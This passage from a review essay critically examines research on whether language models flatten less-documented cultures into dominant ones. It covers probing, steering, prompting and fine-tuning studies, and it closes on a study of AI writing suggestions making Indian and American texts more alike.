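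The other models' defaults make this explanation more likely. In Ministral the most frequent wrong culture is usually Inuit, followed by Japan. In Gemma it is usually the United States, closely followed by the Maasai of East Africa. One might expect a model to choose Inuit, Maasai or Japanese if it had to give an example of "a culture" with nothing to go on. It is hard to believe that Ministral draws on Inuit customs to answer questions about Greek office lunches.

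Decoders also add details of their own. For a science question about controlling mosquitoes, the reading from one of Gemma's middle layers included the principles of thermodynamics. In another check, the team gave the decoders hidden states from phrases such as "The official currency of the United States" and asked for the currency. Accuracy varied by less than 0.03 across layers, including the earliest, so the decoders were probably supplying the currency themselves, as can happen with Patchscopes.

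A simple control would be to give the decoder random numbers instead of a hidden state and ask which culture they represent. The team decoded random numbers to show that real hidden states give readings closer to the model's answers. Counting the countries in the readings from random numbers would show whether Japan, Inuit and Maasai come from the decoders. Inserting hidden states from texts that are plainly about Algeria would also help, because a decoder that seldom produces the word "Algeria" would make the country look absent even when it isn't.

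The rest of each list includes Morocco for Algeria and Kenya for Ethiopia. A fixed habit can't vary with the country like this, so these readings must depend on something in the hidden state. Morocco is on Algeria's list in all three models, and Russia is on Azerbaijan's. France, Algeria's former coloniser, is on Algeria's list in Llama and Ministral but not in Gemma.

Even so, these lists are signs of association more than absorption. China and South Korea appear on each other's lists, as do China and the United States, and without frequencies we can't tell whether one direction is stronger. The questions don't cover Morocco, Russia or France, so the reverse error can't occur for them. A reading of North Africa that later changes to Algeria isn't an error in any important sense. The lists also don't separate questions the model eventually answered correctly from those it got wrong.

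### Gods and heroes in ten traditions

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, published in August 2026, covers mythology instead of everyday customs. Its researchers took 27 roles from a standard catalogue of folklore themes, such as the sun god, the household spirit and the magic weapon. They found a name for each role in ten traditions: Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian. The sun god is Ra in Egypt, Surya in India and Amaterasu in Japan.

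They examined 18 open models with four instruments:

- A probe, trained on hidden states from sentences such as "Amaterasu embodies the role of sun god", had to work out which of the ten traditions the name belonged to.
- The logit lens applies the model's final step to a hidden state from an earlier layer, to see which word the model would write if it stopped there.
- Activation patching copied hidden states from a question about one tradition into the same question about another, to see at which layer this changed the preferred name.
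- For the last measurement, the models answered freely. The researchers put each question in five wordings and counted a name as known if at least three answers were right.

A probe chooses from ten traditions, while a free answer can be anything, so the researchers added a fairer comparison in which the model chose from the ten traditions' names for the same role. The average scores were:

| Task | Score |
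|---|---|
| Tradition, from the spelling of the name alone | 0.60 |
| Tradition, from the model's hidden states | 0.79 |
| Right name, from a choice of ten | 0.67 |
| Right name, in a free answer | 0.26 |

Guessing would score 0.10 on the first three tasks. The spelling score comes from a program that saw only short sequences of letters, and it is high because a name like Konohanasakuya-hime is very unlikely to be Finnish. The models' hidden states added about 19 points to this score on average, but only one to nine points in the four Gemma models.

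In 65% of cases, the probe identified the tradition but the model failed to produce the name, while both failed in only 18%. The logit lens ranked the first token of the right name highest for at least 5% of names only in the last 12% of each model's layers, and patching usually had its greatest effect in the last quarter. The researchers conclude that models represent the traditions separately but lose the distinction at the output. They call this "decoding flattening", as opposed to "representational flattening", in which the hidden states would not distinguish the cultures.

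### Whether the knowledge was there to lose

This conclusion rests on comparing two different tasks, recognition and recall. The probe uses a sentence that contains the name and reads only the name's hidden states. These models process text from left to right, so the description that follows the name can't influence those states. The probe therefore shows that a model can recognise Amaterasu as Japanese. To answer the free question, the model has to recall Amaterasu from "Japanese" and "sun god". People also recognise far more names than they can recall, and failing to recall a name doesn't show that they had it in mind and lost it as they spoke.

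The multiple-choice version has the same problem. All ten options fill the same role, so the model only has to identify which name is Japanese. It could choose Amaterasu without linking her to the sun. The drop is again from recognition (0.67) to recall (0.26).

Unclear questions widen the gap further. The expected Greek sun god is Apollo, so a model that answers Helios, who is the sun itself, gets no credit. Helios is the expected answer for a separate role, the origin of the sun. The expected Norse magic weapon is the sword Gram, so Thor's hammer is marked wrong. This doesn't matter in the multiple-choice version, because Gram is the only Norse option. The researchers found that models did best on roles that popular reference works tie to one famous figure. Some of the supposed loss at the output therefore comes from models giving different but equally reasonable answers.

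Some models don't follow the average pattern of a steady loss from hidden state to multiple choice to free answer. In five models, the multiple-choice score was higher than the probe's. The two largest Gemma models chose the right name about 95% of the time, although the probe identified only 69% of the traditions from their hidden states, so the probe must have missed much of the information in those states. The smallest Llama model scored only 0.20 on multiple choice, largely because it seldom replied with one of the option letters.

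The evidence from the two layer-by-layer methods, patching and the logit lens, is weak. Patching in the last layers is bound to change the answer, because the hidden state at the very end determines the next word. In six of the 18 models, the effect peaked there. If the right name were ready in the middle layers and lost later, the logit lens might show it leading in those layers and then falling back. In most models, the name's first token didn't lead for even a quarter of the names at any layer. The lens is unreliable before the last few layers, as the researchers point out, so this result neither supports their account nor rules it out.

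The study's best evidence comes from asking the questions both in English and in a living language associated with each tradition, such as Finnish or Hindi. On average, models gave 26% of the names when asked in the better of the two languages and 34% when the answers from both were combined. The extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. In the 12 models where the comparison was possible, English plus the other language produced 28% of the names, while twice as many English wordings produced 23%.

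If a model names a Finnish spirit when asked in Finnish but not when asked in English, it almost certainly has the name stored and fails to retrieve it in English. By this measure, such unused knowledge amounts to eight percentage points, while the gap between the probe and the free answers is 53 points. Asking in more languages and wordings might reveal more of it, but there is no reason to assume that this would explain most of the gap.

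### Roman gods and scattered errors

Even if the model stored all the missing names, flattening would require its wrong answers to come from a dominant tradition. The researchers write that models collapse specific names "onto dominant-tradition ones", but most of their evidence suggests that wrong free answers tended to be refusals, evasions or the wrong figure from the right tradition. When a model got all five wordings of a question wrong, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time.

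The 1.1% figure probably understates how often the answers agreed, because it is based on their first words and many replies don't start with the name. Even among the answers the researchers accepted as correct, well under half did. Five replies that all named Zeus but opened differently would count as disagreement. Still, a model that reliably replaced a Finnish god with a Greek one should produce a far higher figure, and the researchers describe the models as exploring instead of settling on one confident substitute. A table of the wrong answers by tradition would be better evidence.

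In the multiple-choice task, models' errors clearly favored another tradition in one case. When models chose the wrong name for a Roman figure, they chose the Greek counterpart 49% of the time, compared with the roughly 11% expected if errors were spread evenly.

The list of names may account for part of this, because the Greek and Roman names are identical in five of the 27 roles (Deucalion, Prometheus, Apollo, Orpheus and Semele). If both copies were among the ten options, a model that identified the right name could only guess which copy counted as Roman. It would then pick the Greek copy in about 9% of all Roman questions, which is nearly half of the Greek choices. Without those, about a third of the remaining errors would still be Greek, three times the chance level.

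It is less clear that this is a failure of the model, because Roman writers identified their gods with Greek ones and retold the Greek stories, so the two traditions do overlap. Absorption also requires that models mistake Greek names for Roman ones less often than the reverse. Models did identify Greek names more often than Roman ones (0.73 against 0.59), which suggests such an imbalance but doesn't establish it. Rome is also one of the best-documented traditions in the study, and the confusion is greatest where two traditions are most alike rather than where text is scarcest. Finnish names, which had the lowest multiple-choice score at 0.58, would be a better test of the effect of scarce text.

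The researchers conjecture that their results extend beyond folklore. The study covers ten traditions, but none from sub-Saharan Africa, the Pacific or the indigenous Americas, where there is probably less text than for any of the ten.

### Neurons that countries share

A different approach is to damage part of a model and see which answers suffer. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, did this with single neurons, the individual numbers that a layer computes. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to a correct answer with the formula:

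score = *n* × ∂*P*/∂*n*

Here *n* is the neuron's value and *P* is the probability of the correct answer. The derivative ∂*P*/∂*n* measures how fast *P* changes as *n* changes, so multiplying it by *n* approximates how much *P* would fall if the neuron were set to zero.

They calculated the scores on BLEnD questions about food, sport and work. To exclude neurons that only help with answering multiple-choice questions, they subtracted the scores obtained on versions with the question removed. They also excluded neurons that respond to country names themselves, which they identified with simple reading exercises. In one exercise, Matthew applies for internships in two countries and hears back from one, and the question is where he went.

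Fewer than 1% of neurons remained, mostly in the MLP components of the early and middle layers. Switching them off in Gemma 3 12B lowered the score on BLEnD questions about family, education and holidays from 64% to 38%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. It did not affect the score on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Switching off the same number of random neurons hardly changed the BLEnD score. The effect was less specific to culture in Llama 3.1 8B, where the score on a test of general common sense also fell, from 77% to 52%.

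The researchers then looked for neurons specific to one country. Across six models, switching off Mexico's neurons harmed answers about Mexico most and, on average, answers about Spain second most. The strongest neuron for Iran also contributed to answers about Azerbaijan, and these two countries had also stood out as a pair in the CF scores. But this neuron helped with only 38% of the questions about Iran, so it seems to encode particular knowledge that applies to both countries rather than Iran as a whole.

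Yamamoto and colleagues report that related countries tend to affect each other, so this overlap also has no clear direction. Some of it is surely appropriate, because Spain and Mexico share many everyday answers and a model would gain nothing by storing each one twice. To show absorption, the team would have to find a neuron that contributes to Spain's answer on a question about Mexico, where Mexicans would answer differently. Their scores can't show this because they only measure contributions to correct answers.

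For the same reason, the location of these neurons shows which layers a model relies on when it answers correctly, but not where errors arise. Which layers those are is in some dispute. An earlier study by Namazifard and Galke found culture neurons mainly in the upper layers, but Yamamoto and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result with Gemma 3 12B. Switching off the neurons that the earlier method selected barely changed the scores. They suspect that those neurons respond to a culture's typical words rather than to knowledge about it.

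### The two Koreas

North and South Korea are one of the pairs in which absorption seemed most likely. *Language over Content* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared what happens inside Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024, when it completes statements about the two countries. The study turned 50 BLEnD questions into statements such as "The most famous football player in the UK is" and translated every country's statements into every language in the study. It covered seven countries and treated the Korean of the North and of the South as separate languages, along with British and American English and the Spanish of Spain and Mexico.

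For each statement, they broke the model's computation down into features, patterns that are easier to interpret than single neurons, and recorded how strongly each feature influenced others on the way to the answer. They then measured how far two of these networks overlap:

overlap = sum of the smaller weights / sum of the larger weights

For each connection, the formula compares the weights in the two networks. It then divides the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If one network has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two connections and the other has 0.2 and 0.8, the overlap is (0.2 + 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 0.43. Identical networks score 1, and networks with no connections in common score 0.

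Language had a much larger effect on overlap than country did. The same questions about South Korea overlapped by 0.01 between Korean and English, while questions about different countries in the same language often overlapped by 0.3 or more. The exception was questions about North and South Korea asked in Korean, which overlapped by 0.10 in South Korean wording and 0.04 in North Korean wording, compared with 0.44 to 0.57 in other languages.

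Taken at face value, this is the opposite of flattening, because the model keeps the two countries furthest apart in their own language. Cho and colleagues leave the cause open. Their other figures suggest an explanation that has nothing to do with culture. These are the overlaps in American English:

| Pairs of countries | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Among South Korea, North Korea, the US and the UK | 0.30–0.56 |
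| Among Spain, Mexico and China | 0.43–0.54 |
| Between the two groups | 0.15–0.19 |

Apart from having a one-word English name, Spain has little in common with China that it doesn't also share with the United Kingdom. The other countries' names have two words, if "the" counts. The extra word shifts every later word by one position. If the method treats the same feature in a different position as a different feature, the networks for names of different lengths will hardly match.

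South Korean wording divides the countries just as oddly, grouping North Korea with the United States, the United Kingdom and China, and South Korea with Spain and Mexico. Overlaps are at least 0.30 within these groups and at most 0.10 between them. This is probably because the model splits the Korean names of the two countries into different numbers of tokens. Repeating the comparison with names of equal length would test this. Until then, the low overlap isn't evidence that the model distinguishes the two Koreas, and high overlaps between other countries aren't evidence of flattening. The strong effect of language could come partly from the same problem, because translation changes the length and word order of the whole sentence.

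### The middle layers or the output

*CulTrace* and the mythology study both include Llama 3.1 8B, so their results can be compared. The probe identified a god's tradition best at layer 8. In the BLEnD questions, the right country first appeared in the readings between layers 13 and 22, depending on the country. Patching at around layer 28 had the greatest effect on which name the model preferred. These could well be successive stages of one process, in which the model identifies names early, carries the country forward through the middle layers and selects an answer near the end.

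The two studies disagree only about what follows from this. Yu and colleagues recommend strengthening the middle layers for less-represented cultures. The mythology researchers expect training on more text from those cultures to help little, because they think the model already has most of the knowledge, and they prefer to work on the output. They also compare their study with the earlier version of Yu and colleagues' work and consider it possible that both kinds of failure could exist in the same model.

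The readings in *CulTrace* show which country a decoder names, and the probe shows whether a god's name is recognisable as Finnish or Greek. Neither has shown where wrong answers come from. Explaining flattening requires knowing, for example, whether the right Algerian dish was available to the model when it wrote a Moroccan one.

The claim about the output is the weaker of the two because it rests mainly on comparing recognition with recall. The bilingual test did find retrieval failures, but they are a small part of the gap. *CulTrace* has better evidence that something differs between countries in the middle layers, since the countries appear in a similar order in three models, with Algeria and Azerbaijan last in each. It is unknown whether the delay does any harm. If models look up customs mainly in the early and middle layers, as the work on neurons suggests, a country that appears only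 at layer 22 may be too late for the lookup. The model would then have to answer from whatever was there before, such as "North Africa", which would be a mechanism for absorption. *CulTrace*'s data could test this, because questions about Algeria in which the country appears early should then get more correct answers, and fewer Moroccan or French ones, than those in which it appears late.

A more direct test would begin with questions that a model is known to answer with another country's details, such as a question about Algeria that gets a Moroccan answer. Researchers could track the probabilities of both answers through the layers, then copy in hidden states from a wording of the question that produces the right answer. If the Algerian answer is more probable in the middle layers but less probable at the end, the error arises at the output stage. If it is never the more probable answer,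 the model either failed to retrieve it or never learned it, and researchers could distinguish between those two only by asking the question in other wordings and languages.

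## What changes the result: prompts, steering and further training

Attempts to correct flattening can also show what causes it. A prompt that adds no facts can only bring out what a model already has, while new text can supply what it lacks. Asking about mythology in two languages, without adding facts, recovered only some of the missing names.

### Naming the country

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, tested several such changes across 75 countries. Their test, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios drawn from the Cultural Atlas, a website that describes countries' customs. A language model turned each custom into a scenario that doesn't name the country. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party, and the question is what the host should do with it. According to the Atlas's profile of Indonesia, the host puts it aside to open later.

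Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B answered in their own words, and two other models judged whether the advice matched the documented custom. These are the percentages that did:

| Information added to the scenario | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| True custom, no country | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and true custom | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
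| Country and false custom | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

When the prompt named no country, the models' answers fitted Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States better than the other 70 countries, by 21.8 to 26.3 points depending on the model. Naming the country cut this gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. A country's name doesn't describe its customs, so the models must already have contained information about many of them. Most of the English-speaking countries' advantage came from how the models answered when no country was named.

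Arif and colleagues read 45 wrong answers to prompts that named no country. Nearly all defaulted to direct, punctual and egalitarian office manners, such as treating a fifteen-minute delay as unprofessional. When prompts did name the country, 36 of 60 partly correct answers gave accurate advice about it but left out the custom in question, and only eight recommended something else. For a free weekend in Hungary, for example, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks but not time with family.

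Such omissions are closer to narrowing than to absorption. However, the sample excluded answers that the judges had marked as simply wrong, where another country's customs would be most likely to appear. The multiple-choice version of CultureLens can't detect those customs either, because its wrong option is the opposite of the true custom (opening the present at once) rather than a neighbouring country's custom.

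Unlike most tests, CultureLens includes some thinly documented countries, such as Samoa, Tonga, South Sudan and Timor-Leste. Naming the country improved the answers for every country except Canada, where the answers were already good without it. Mongolia, Azerbaijan and Algeria are not in the test, and Arif and colleagues don't report separate results for thinly documented countries.

### How far a name moves the hidden state

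The team also measured what a country's name changes inside the model. They took the hidden state of the last token before the answer, once with the country named and once without, and calculated:

shift = length of the difference between the two states / length of the state without a country

A shift of 0.4 means the name moves the state by 40% of its original length. In all three models, the average shift across a country's scenarios was smallest for the United States, at 52 to 73% of the average for countries outside the English-speaking group. Country names that moved the state further also tended to improve the answers more, with correlations of 0.56 for Llama, 0.49 for Gemma and 0.65 for Qwen. Without the five English-speaking countries, the correlations were still 0.40 to 0.59.

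Arif and colleagues conclude that a model given no country already behaves as if the prompt had named the United States. The answers are consistent with this, but a small shift in the hidden state can have another cause. If a model has learned little about Tonga, naming it may hardly change the hidden state and won't improve the answers much. Tonga would then strengthen the correlation despite being far from the American default. Looking for countries with both small shifts and poor answers would show how often this happens.

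The hidden states keep some real differences between countries. Among the 43 countries that the World Values Survey covers, those with similar survey answers tended to have similar hidden states (correlations of 0.28 to 0.52). Accounting for geography lowered the correlations to between 0.23 and 0.44, so the models aren't just grouping neighbours.

### Supplying facts, including false ones

If a model lacks knowledge about a country, an obvious remedy is retrieval, where a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. The CultureLens results suggest that this can work well when the documents are correct. When the prompt included both the country and the true custom, all three models gave suitable advice more than 92% of the time.

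Naming the country still made a difference when the prompt stated the custom. For non-English-speaking countries, models followed a true custom that conflicted with their default in 61 to 67% of cases when the prompt didn't say where the custom applied, and in 88 to 92% when it did. For example, when a prompt stated that most people point with their chins, Gemma responded that this was false, but it accepted the custom when the prompt added that the scene was in Samoa.

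Llama and Gemma accepted false customs almost as readily. When a stated custom conflicted with the answer they would otherwise have given for the country, they adopted it in about 85% of cases if it was true and in 74% (Llama) and 77% (Gemma) if it was false. Qwen was more discriminating, adopting 85% of the true customs but only 49% of the false ones. Llama, for example, correctly described declining a second helping in Sweden as polite, but called it impolite after the prompt said so. The source that the prompt gave for a false custom made a large difference to how often the answers were still right (in per cent):

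| How the prompt presented the false custom | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| As coming from a guide to local customs | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Without a source | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| As hearsay | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| Followed by the user's own doubts | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

Retrieved documents usually look like the first case. Arif and colleagues didn't test a retrieval system, but their results suggest that these models would repeat most of its errors. If a retrieved page presented a Chinese custom as Mongolian, the answer would show absorption even if the model had learned the Mongolian custom correctly. Retrieval is most needed for thinly documented countries, but the danger is probably greatest there too, because models resisted false customs less often for countries they already answered poorly about (correlations of 0.31 to 0.56).

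The team blocked the model's attention to the false statement to test whether the statement had erased the model's knowledge. On questions that Llama had answered correctly when given only the country, this raised the share of right answers from 25.5% to 88.9%. Some of this increase was to be expected, because blocking a statement in every layer is almost the same as leaving it out, and the team had chosen questions that Llama got right without it. Blocking the statement only in layers 12 to 15, out of 32, raised the share to 66.0%. This result is more informative because it indicates that a false claim in the prompt takes effect mainly in the middle layers. Flattening without such a claim may arise elsewhere in the model.

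### When naming a country makes things worse

Naming a country in the prompt is a less reliable way to correct the values a model expresses. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave Hofstede's 24-question survey to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They either told the models to answer for China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States, or named no country. They then added up the differences between the models' scores and the real scores on Hofstede's six dimensions.

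Over all six countries, naming the country brought seven of the eight models closer to the real scores. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance fell from 1,037 points to 792. Llama 3.1 405B, the exception, moved further from the real scores for five of the six countries.

The oddest result was for France. When the prompt named France, the eight models' combined distance from French scores rose from 1,310 to 1,489, while their combined distance from American scores fell from 1,028 to 909. Every model ended up closer to American scores than to French ones. GPT-5, for example, was 159 points from the French scores and 75 from the American scores.

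This looks like absorption as defined here, but France is far too well documented for a lack of text to explain it. Part of it may come from the scoring, because Luther and Brown added a constant to each dimension to centre the results on 50, and a different constant could change which country a model is closest to. The comparison also covered only six countries, including the United States, so the models' picture of France might resemble Belgium or Canada even more.

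Naming the country worked better for the four newer models that Daryani and colleagues tested. They had the models estimate how many people would choose each option, while Luther and Brown collected single answers, so the form of the question may matter as much as the age of the model. All six countries in the Hofstede test are fairly well documented, so the test offers no evidence about countries like Ethiopia.

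### Steering with a direction

Steering changes the hidden states directly. A researcher runs the model on many prompts with a feature, such as a stated country, and on the same prompts without it. The difference between the average hidden states is a direction, *v*, which the researcher then adds while the model writes:

new hidden state = old hidden state + *α* × *v*

The number *α* sets the strength of the steering. Since the prompt stays the same, researchers can use steering to test whether a model has local knowledge that an ordinary question doesn't bring out.

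*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) shows that models can have a local answer available but not give it when asked in the local language. When asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, GPT-4o said orange, but it correctly said green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The researchers measured such gaps by having models choose between an American answer and a local one, for example whether a likely name was George or Sergey. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap between asking in the local language and naming the country.

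They then steered Gemma 2 9B with directions made from prompts such as "I live in Turkey". The table gives the percentage of local answers. The third column uses an average of the directions for countries other than the one in the question.

| Country | No country named | Other countries' directions | Own direction | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 68.4 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
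| France | 59.7 | 63.8 | 67.2 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 69.1 | 74.4 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 91.3 |

A steering direction built from the other countries raised the share of Russian answers by 14 percentage points, even though it contained nothing specific to Russia. The direction seems to make the model rely more on the culture associated with the prompt's language. Veselovsky and colleagues found a similar improvement when the options came from several countries, which suggests that the direction does more than push the model away from the American option.

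When the prompt was in English and named no country, the model chose the American answer only 60% of the time, compared with 90% when the prompt named the United States.

Naming the country in the prompt corrected the default better than steering did in every case, but it could also make stories less varied. When models wrote 30 versions of each of 24 short stories, naming the country made the versions more alike, and a judging model rated them more stereotyped. Steered stories stayed nearly as varied as stories written with no country named. No local readers checked the stories, and Bangladesh was the only country tested that comes close to being thinly documented.

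### Steering with features

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) built steering directions from the features of sparse autoencoders. These networks break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable subject, such as olives or British politics. The team selected the features that best predicted which of 22 countries a statement was about and strengthened those typical of the target country.

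Two models judged creative writing by Gemma 2 9B, comparing steered texts with texts from a prompt that named the country. They rated the steered texts more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%, with the rest tied. On rare cultural details, the steered texts won 53% of comparisons and lost 17%. Steering and naming the country together did slightly better, winning 55% on faithfulness and 59% on rare details. If the details are accurate, the model had knowledge that just naming the country didn't bring out.

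These figures probably overstate how well steering works. For each country, the team chose the weakest steering strength whose faithfulness score beat the score for naming the country in the prompt. Unless they made that choice on separate texts, some of the later wins are a result of the selection. For Egypt, steering alone won 5 comparisons and lost 11, but it won 13 and lost 5 when the prompt also named Egypt.

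Khanuja and colleagues tested the method only on well-documented countries, because they required at least 500 statements about each country in CANDLE. The method itself needs many statements to find a country's features, so it is hardest to apply to less-documented countries, where flattening should be worst.

Steering can also blur the differences between neighbouring countries. When the team steered towards Japan, the text also became more similar to their profiles of South Korea and China. They interpret this as the model activating a coherent region, but it could equally add Chinese details to a description of Japan. Statements about China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand also shared a feature automatically labelled as Chinese places, and features centred on China dominated this group. This is weak evidence that China dominates the model's representation of the region, since the labels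 may be wrong and some Thai statements may mention China for good reason.

### Shifting one value shifts another

Steering values has a similar problem. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports attempts to move models along one axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map without changing the other. The researchers measured the side effect with an entanglement ratio:

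entanglement = movement on the other axis / movement on the intended axis

A ratio of 0 would mean that steering moved a model only along the intended axis. With simple steering, the models' overall ratios were 0.72 to 0.81, so moving a model one point towards secular values would also move it about three-quarters of a point on the other axis.

Some of this reflects real societies, since the two axes have a correlation of 0.47 across countries. If countries varied equally on both axes, a country one point higher on the first would average about 0.47 points higher on the second, and the models' ratios are larger than that. The comparison is rough, because random movement could also raise the ratio, but it suggests that steering links the two axes more tightly than they are linked across real countries. A country with an unusual combination, such as traditional views on religion and strong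 support for free expression, could then be described as having the more common one.

The method of steering also matters. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compares ways of steering personal values and finds that some preserve the relationships psychologists expect between values. Others steer the target value about as accurately but shift related values unpredictably. The study doesn't establish whether this holds across cultures.

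### Training on customs

Fine-tuning can supply new facts, but it can also teach a model to use what it has. Arif and colleagues trained their three models on scenarios from 67 countries and kept eight other countries for testing. One version of each model learned only from prompts that named the country. A second version also trained on prompts with values, true customs and false customs, and learned to correct the false ones. The table gives the percentage of suitable answers for two of the models:

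| Model and training | Country named, trained countries | Country named, new countries | True custom, new countries | False custom, new countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 58.6 | 60.2 | 91.5 | 17.1 |
| Llama, country only | 70.4 | 67.0 | 99.5 | 6.3 |
| Llama, with false customs | 70.1 | 68.2 | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| Qwen, before | 73.7 | 73.7 | 95.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen, country only | 78.2 | 77.3 | 100.0 | 18.3 |
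| Qwen, with false customs | 76.8 | 74.4 | 88.8 | 93.4 |

After training on country names alone, Llama improved by 11.8 points on the trained countries and 6.8 points on countries left out of training. Qwen gained 4.5 and 3.6 points. The models can't have learned the new countries' customs from examples about other countries, so much of the gain must come from a better way of answering, such as committing to a local custom instead of giving general advice.

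No version exceeded 79% when the prompt named only the country. The remaining shortfall is probably due to a mixture of missing knowledge and strict judging. Similarly, tagging the training data by culture improved judgments of acceptable behaviour but not knowledge of everyday facts.

Training on country names alone made the models even more likely to accept false customs. Training on examples that included false customs fixed this, even for countries not in the training examples, but the models then rejected some true customs. Arif and colleagues warn that such a model may dismiss a person who describes a real custom of their own community. This would be a particular problem for less-documented countries, where a local user may know far more than the model.

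### Training on one group's answers

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) tests a cheaper approach, which is to train models only on the groups they represent worst. The models answered one survey question, on the importance of God in a person's life, as Chinese, Slovak and American people of different ages and education levels. The error measure runs from 0, a perfect match with the survey, to 1.

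Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, did worst on five groups of Americans. After the researchers trained it on those groups' typical answers to non-religious questions, its average error for them on the question about God fell by 16.8%. They interpret this as a sign that the model learned American response patterns that carry over to a new subject.

The results for other groups suggest a simpler explanation, that Bielik learned to give higher numbers to everybody. Higher numbers fit religious Americans and Slovaks but not the mostly secular Chinese. Errors for Slovaks fell by 10.4% on average, while errors for Chinese people rose by 50.2%. Among the remaining American groups, errors fell for six and rose for six. The five groups with the largest errors were all American before training and all older Chinese people afterwards.

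As a side effect, training a model on one country made its answers about another less accurate and closer to its answers about the first, which resembles flattening. The overall average doesn't reveal this effect, since it showed no significant change for the groups outside the training data. Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model, got 13.9% worse on average on the Chinese groups it trained on, while its answers about Americans improved. Both results concern a single question and three well-documented countries.

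Yamamoto and colleagues found that further training on general language tests can also reduce a model's cultural understanding when the training changes parts that contain many of the neurons the model uses for culture.

### Regional models

Some developers build models for a particular region or language, such as SEA-LION for Southeast Asia and Kan-LLaMA for Kannada, an Indian language. The anthropologist Gareth Barkin objects in Asia Times that these models add local vocabulary and cultural information to American models, and that their core reasoning remains tied to the original training.

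Barkin's evidence comes from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When asked to define the Indonesian word *malu*, the models gave definitions that included a person's place among others as well as shame. But when the word appeared in a scenario, their answers described a private feeling to manage through self-reflection and confidence. The models could produce at least some of the right information when asked for it, but their answers to the scenario didn't use it. The article gives no counts and reports no test of SEA-LION or Kan-LLaMA, so its criticism of regional models is an inference from how their developers built them.

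The inference is plausible but not certain, since fine-tuning can change a model's default country considerably, as it did in the OLMo models. Building a model locally also doesn't guarantee that its answers will reflect local views. Barkin says Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen have a distinctly Chinese perspective, but when Luther and Brown named no country, the DeepSeek models' answers were further from China than from any of the other five countries. Qwen3-4B's errors on the question about God were larger for Chinese people than for Americans or Slovaks.

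The results for Bielik, a Polish model, slightly support the case for regional models. Before the extra training, its average error was lower for Slovaks (0.249) than for Americans (0.288). Slovaks stood in for Poles because the survey data included no Poles. However, its error was lowest for Chinese people (0.173). Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute this to the Chinese answers being bunched at the low end of the scale, which made them easier to match.

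A fair test of the criticism would be to put the same questions to a regional model and the foreign model it was built from. If SEA-LION answered more questions about Laos correctly than the original model, but its remaining errors leaned towards the United States just as strongly, Barkin would be right that the extra training leaves that lean in place.

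## Whether flattening passes from models to the people who use them

A model that describes Mongolia badly does limited harm if Mongolians ignore it, but many researchers fear that people who write with a model's help will gradually adopt its description of their country. Without human input, models repeat a few names and dishes, but people who write with them can reject their suggestions.

### Favourite foods and festivals

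Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this on 60 Indians and 58 Americans, all of whom had lived in one country since birth. Each participant wrote three short texts in English about their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and a fourth asking their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, who could accept the suggestions with the Tab key as they typed. The others wrote unaided. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

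The team turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and compared the lists with a standard measure called cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions in the two lists, and |*a*| is the magnitude of list *a*. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1.

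Indian and American texts on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts also became more alike within each country. A program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time for unaided texts and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have scored about 55%.

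Cosine similarity doesn't show which group's writing moved towards the other's, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared assisted texts from one country with unaided texts from the other. Similarity rose by 0.22 standard deviations when only the Indians had suggestions and by 0.12 when only the Americans did. They conclude that the suggestions pushed Indians towards Western styles more than they pushed Americans towards Indian ones.

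The convergence is fairly convincing, but its direction is less certain. The difference between 0.22 and 0.12 is small, and the significance tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although they come from only 118 people. Suggestions also made up 53% of the Indians' texts and 42% of the Americans', which by itself would bring the Indians' writing closer to GPT-4o's style. If both groups accept stock phrases such as "finds you well", their emails will be hard to tell apart, whether or not the phrases are particularly American.

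### What happened to Diwali

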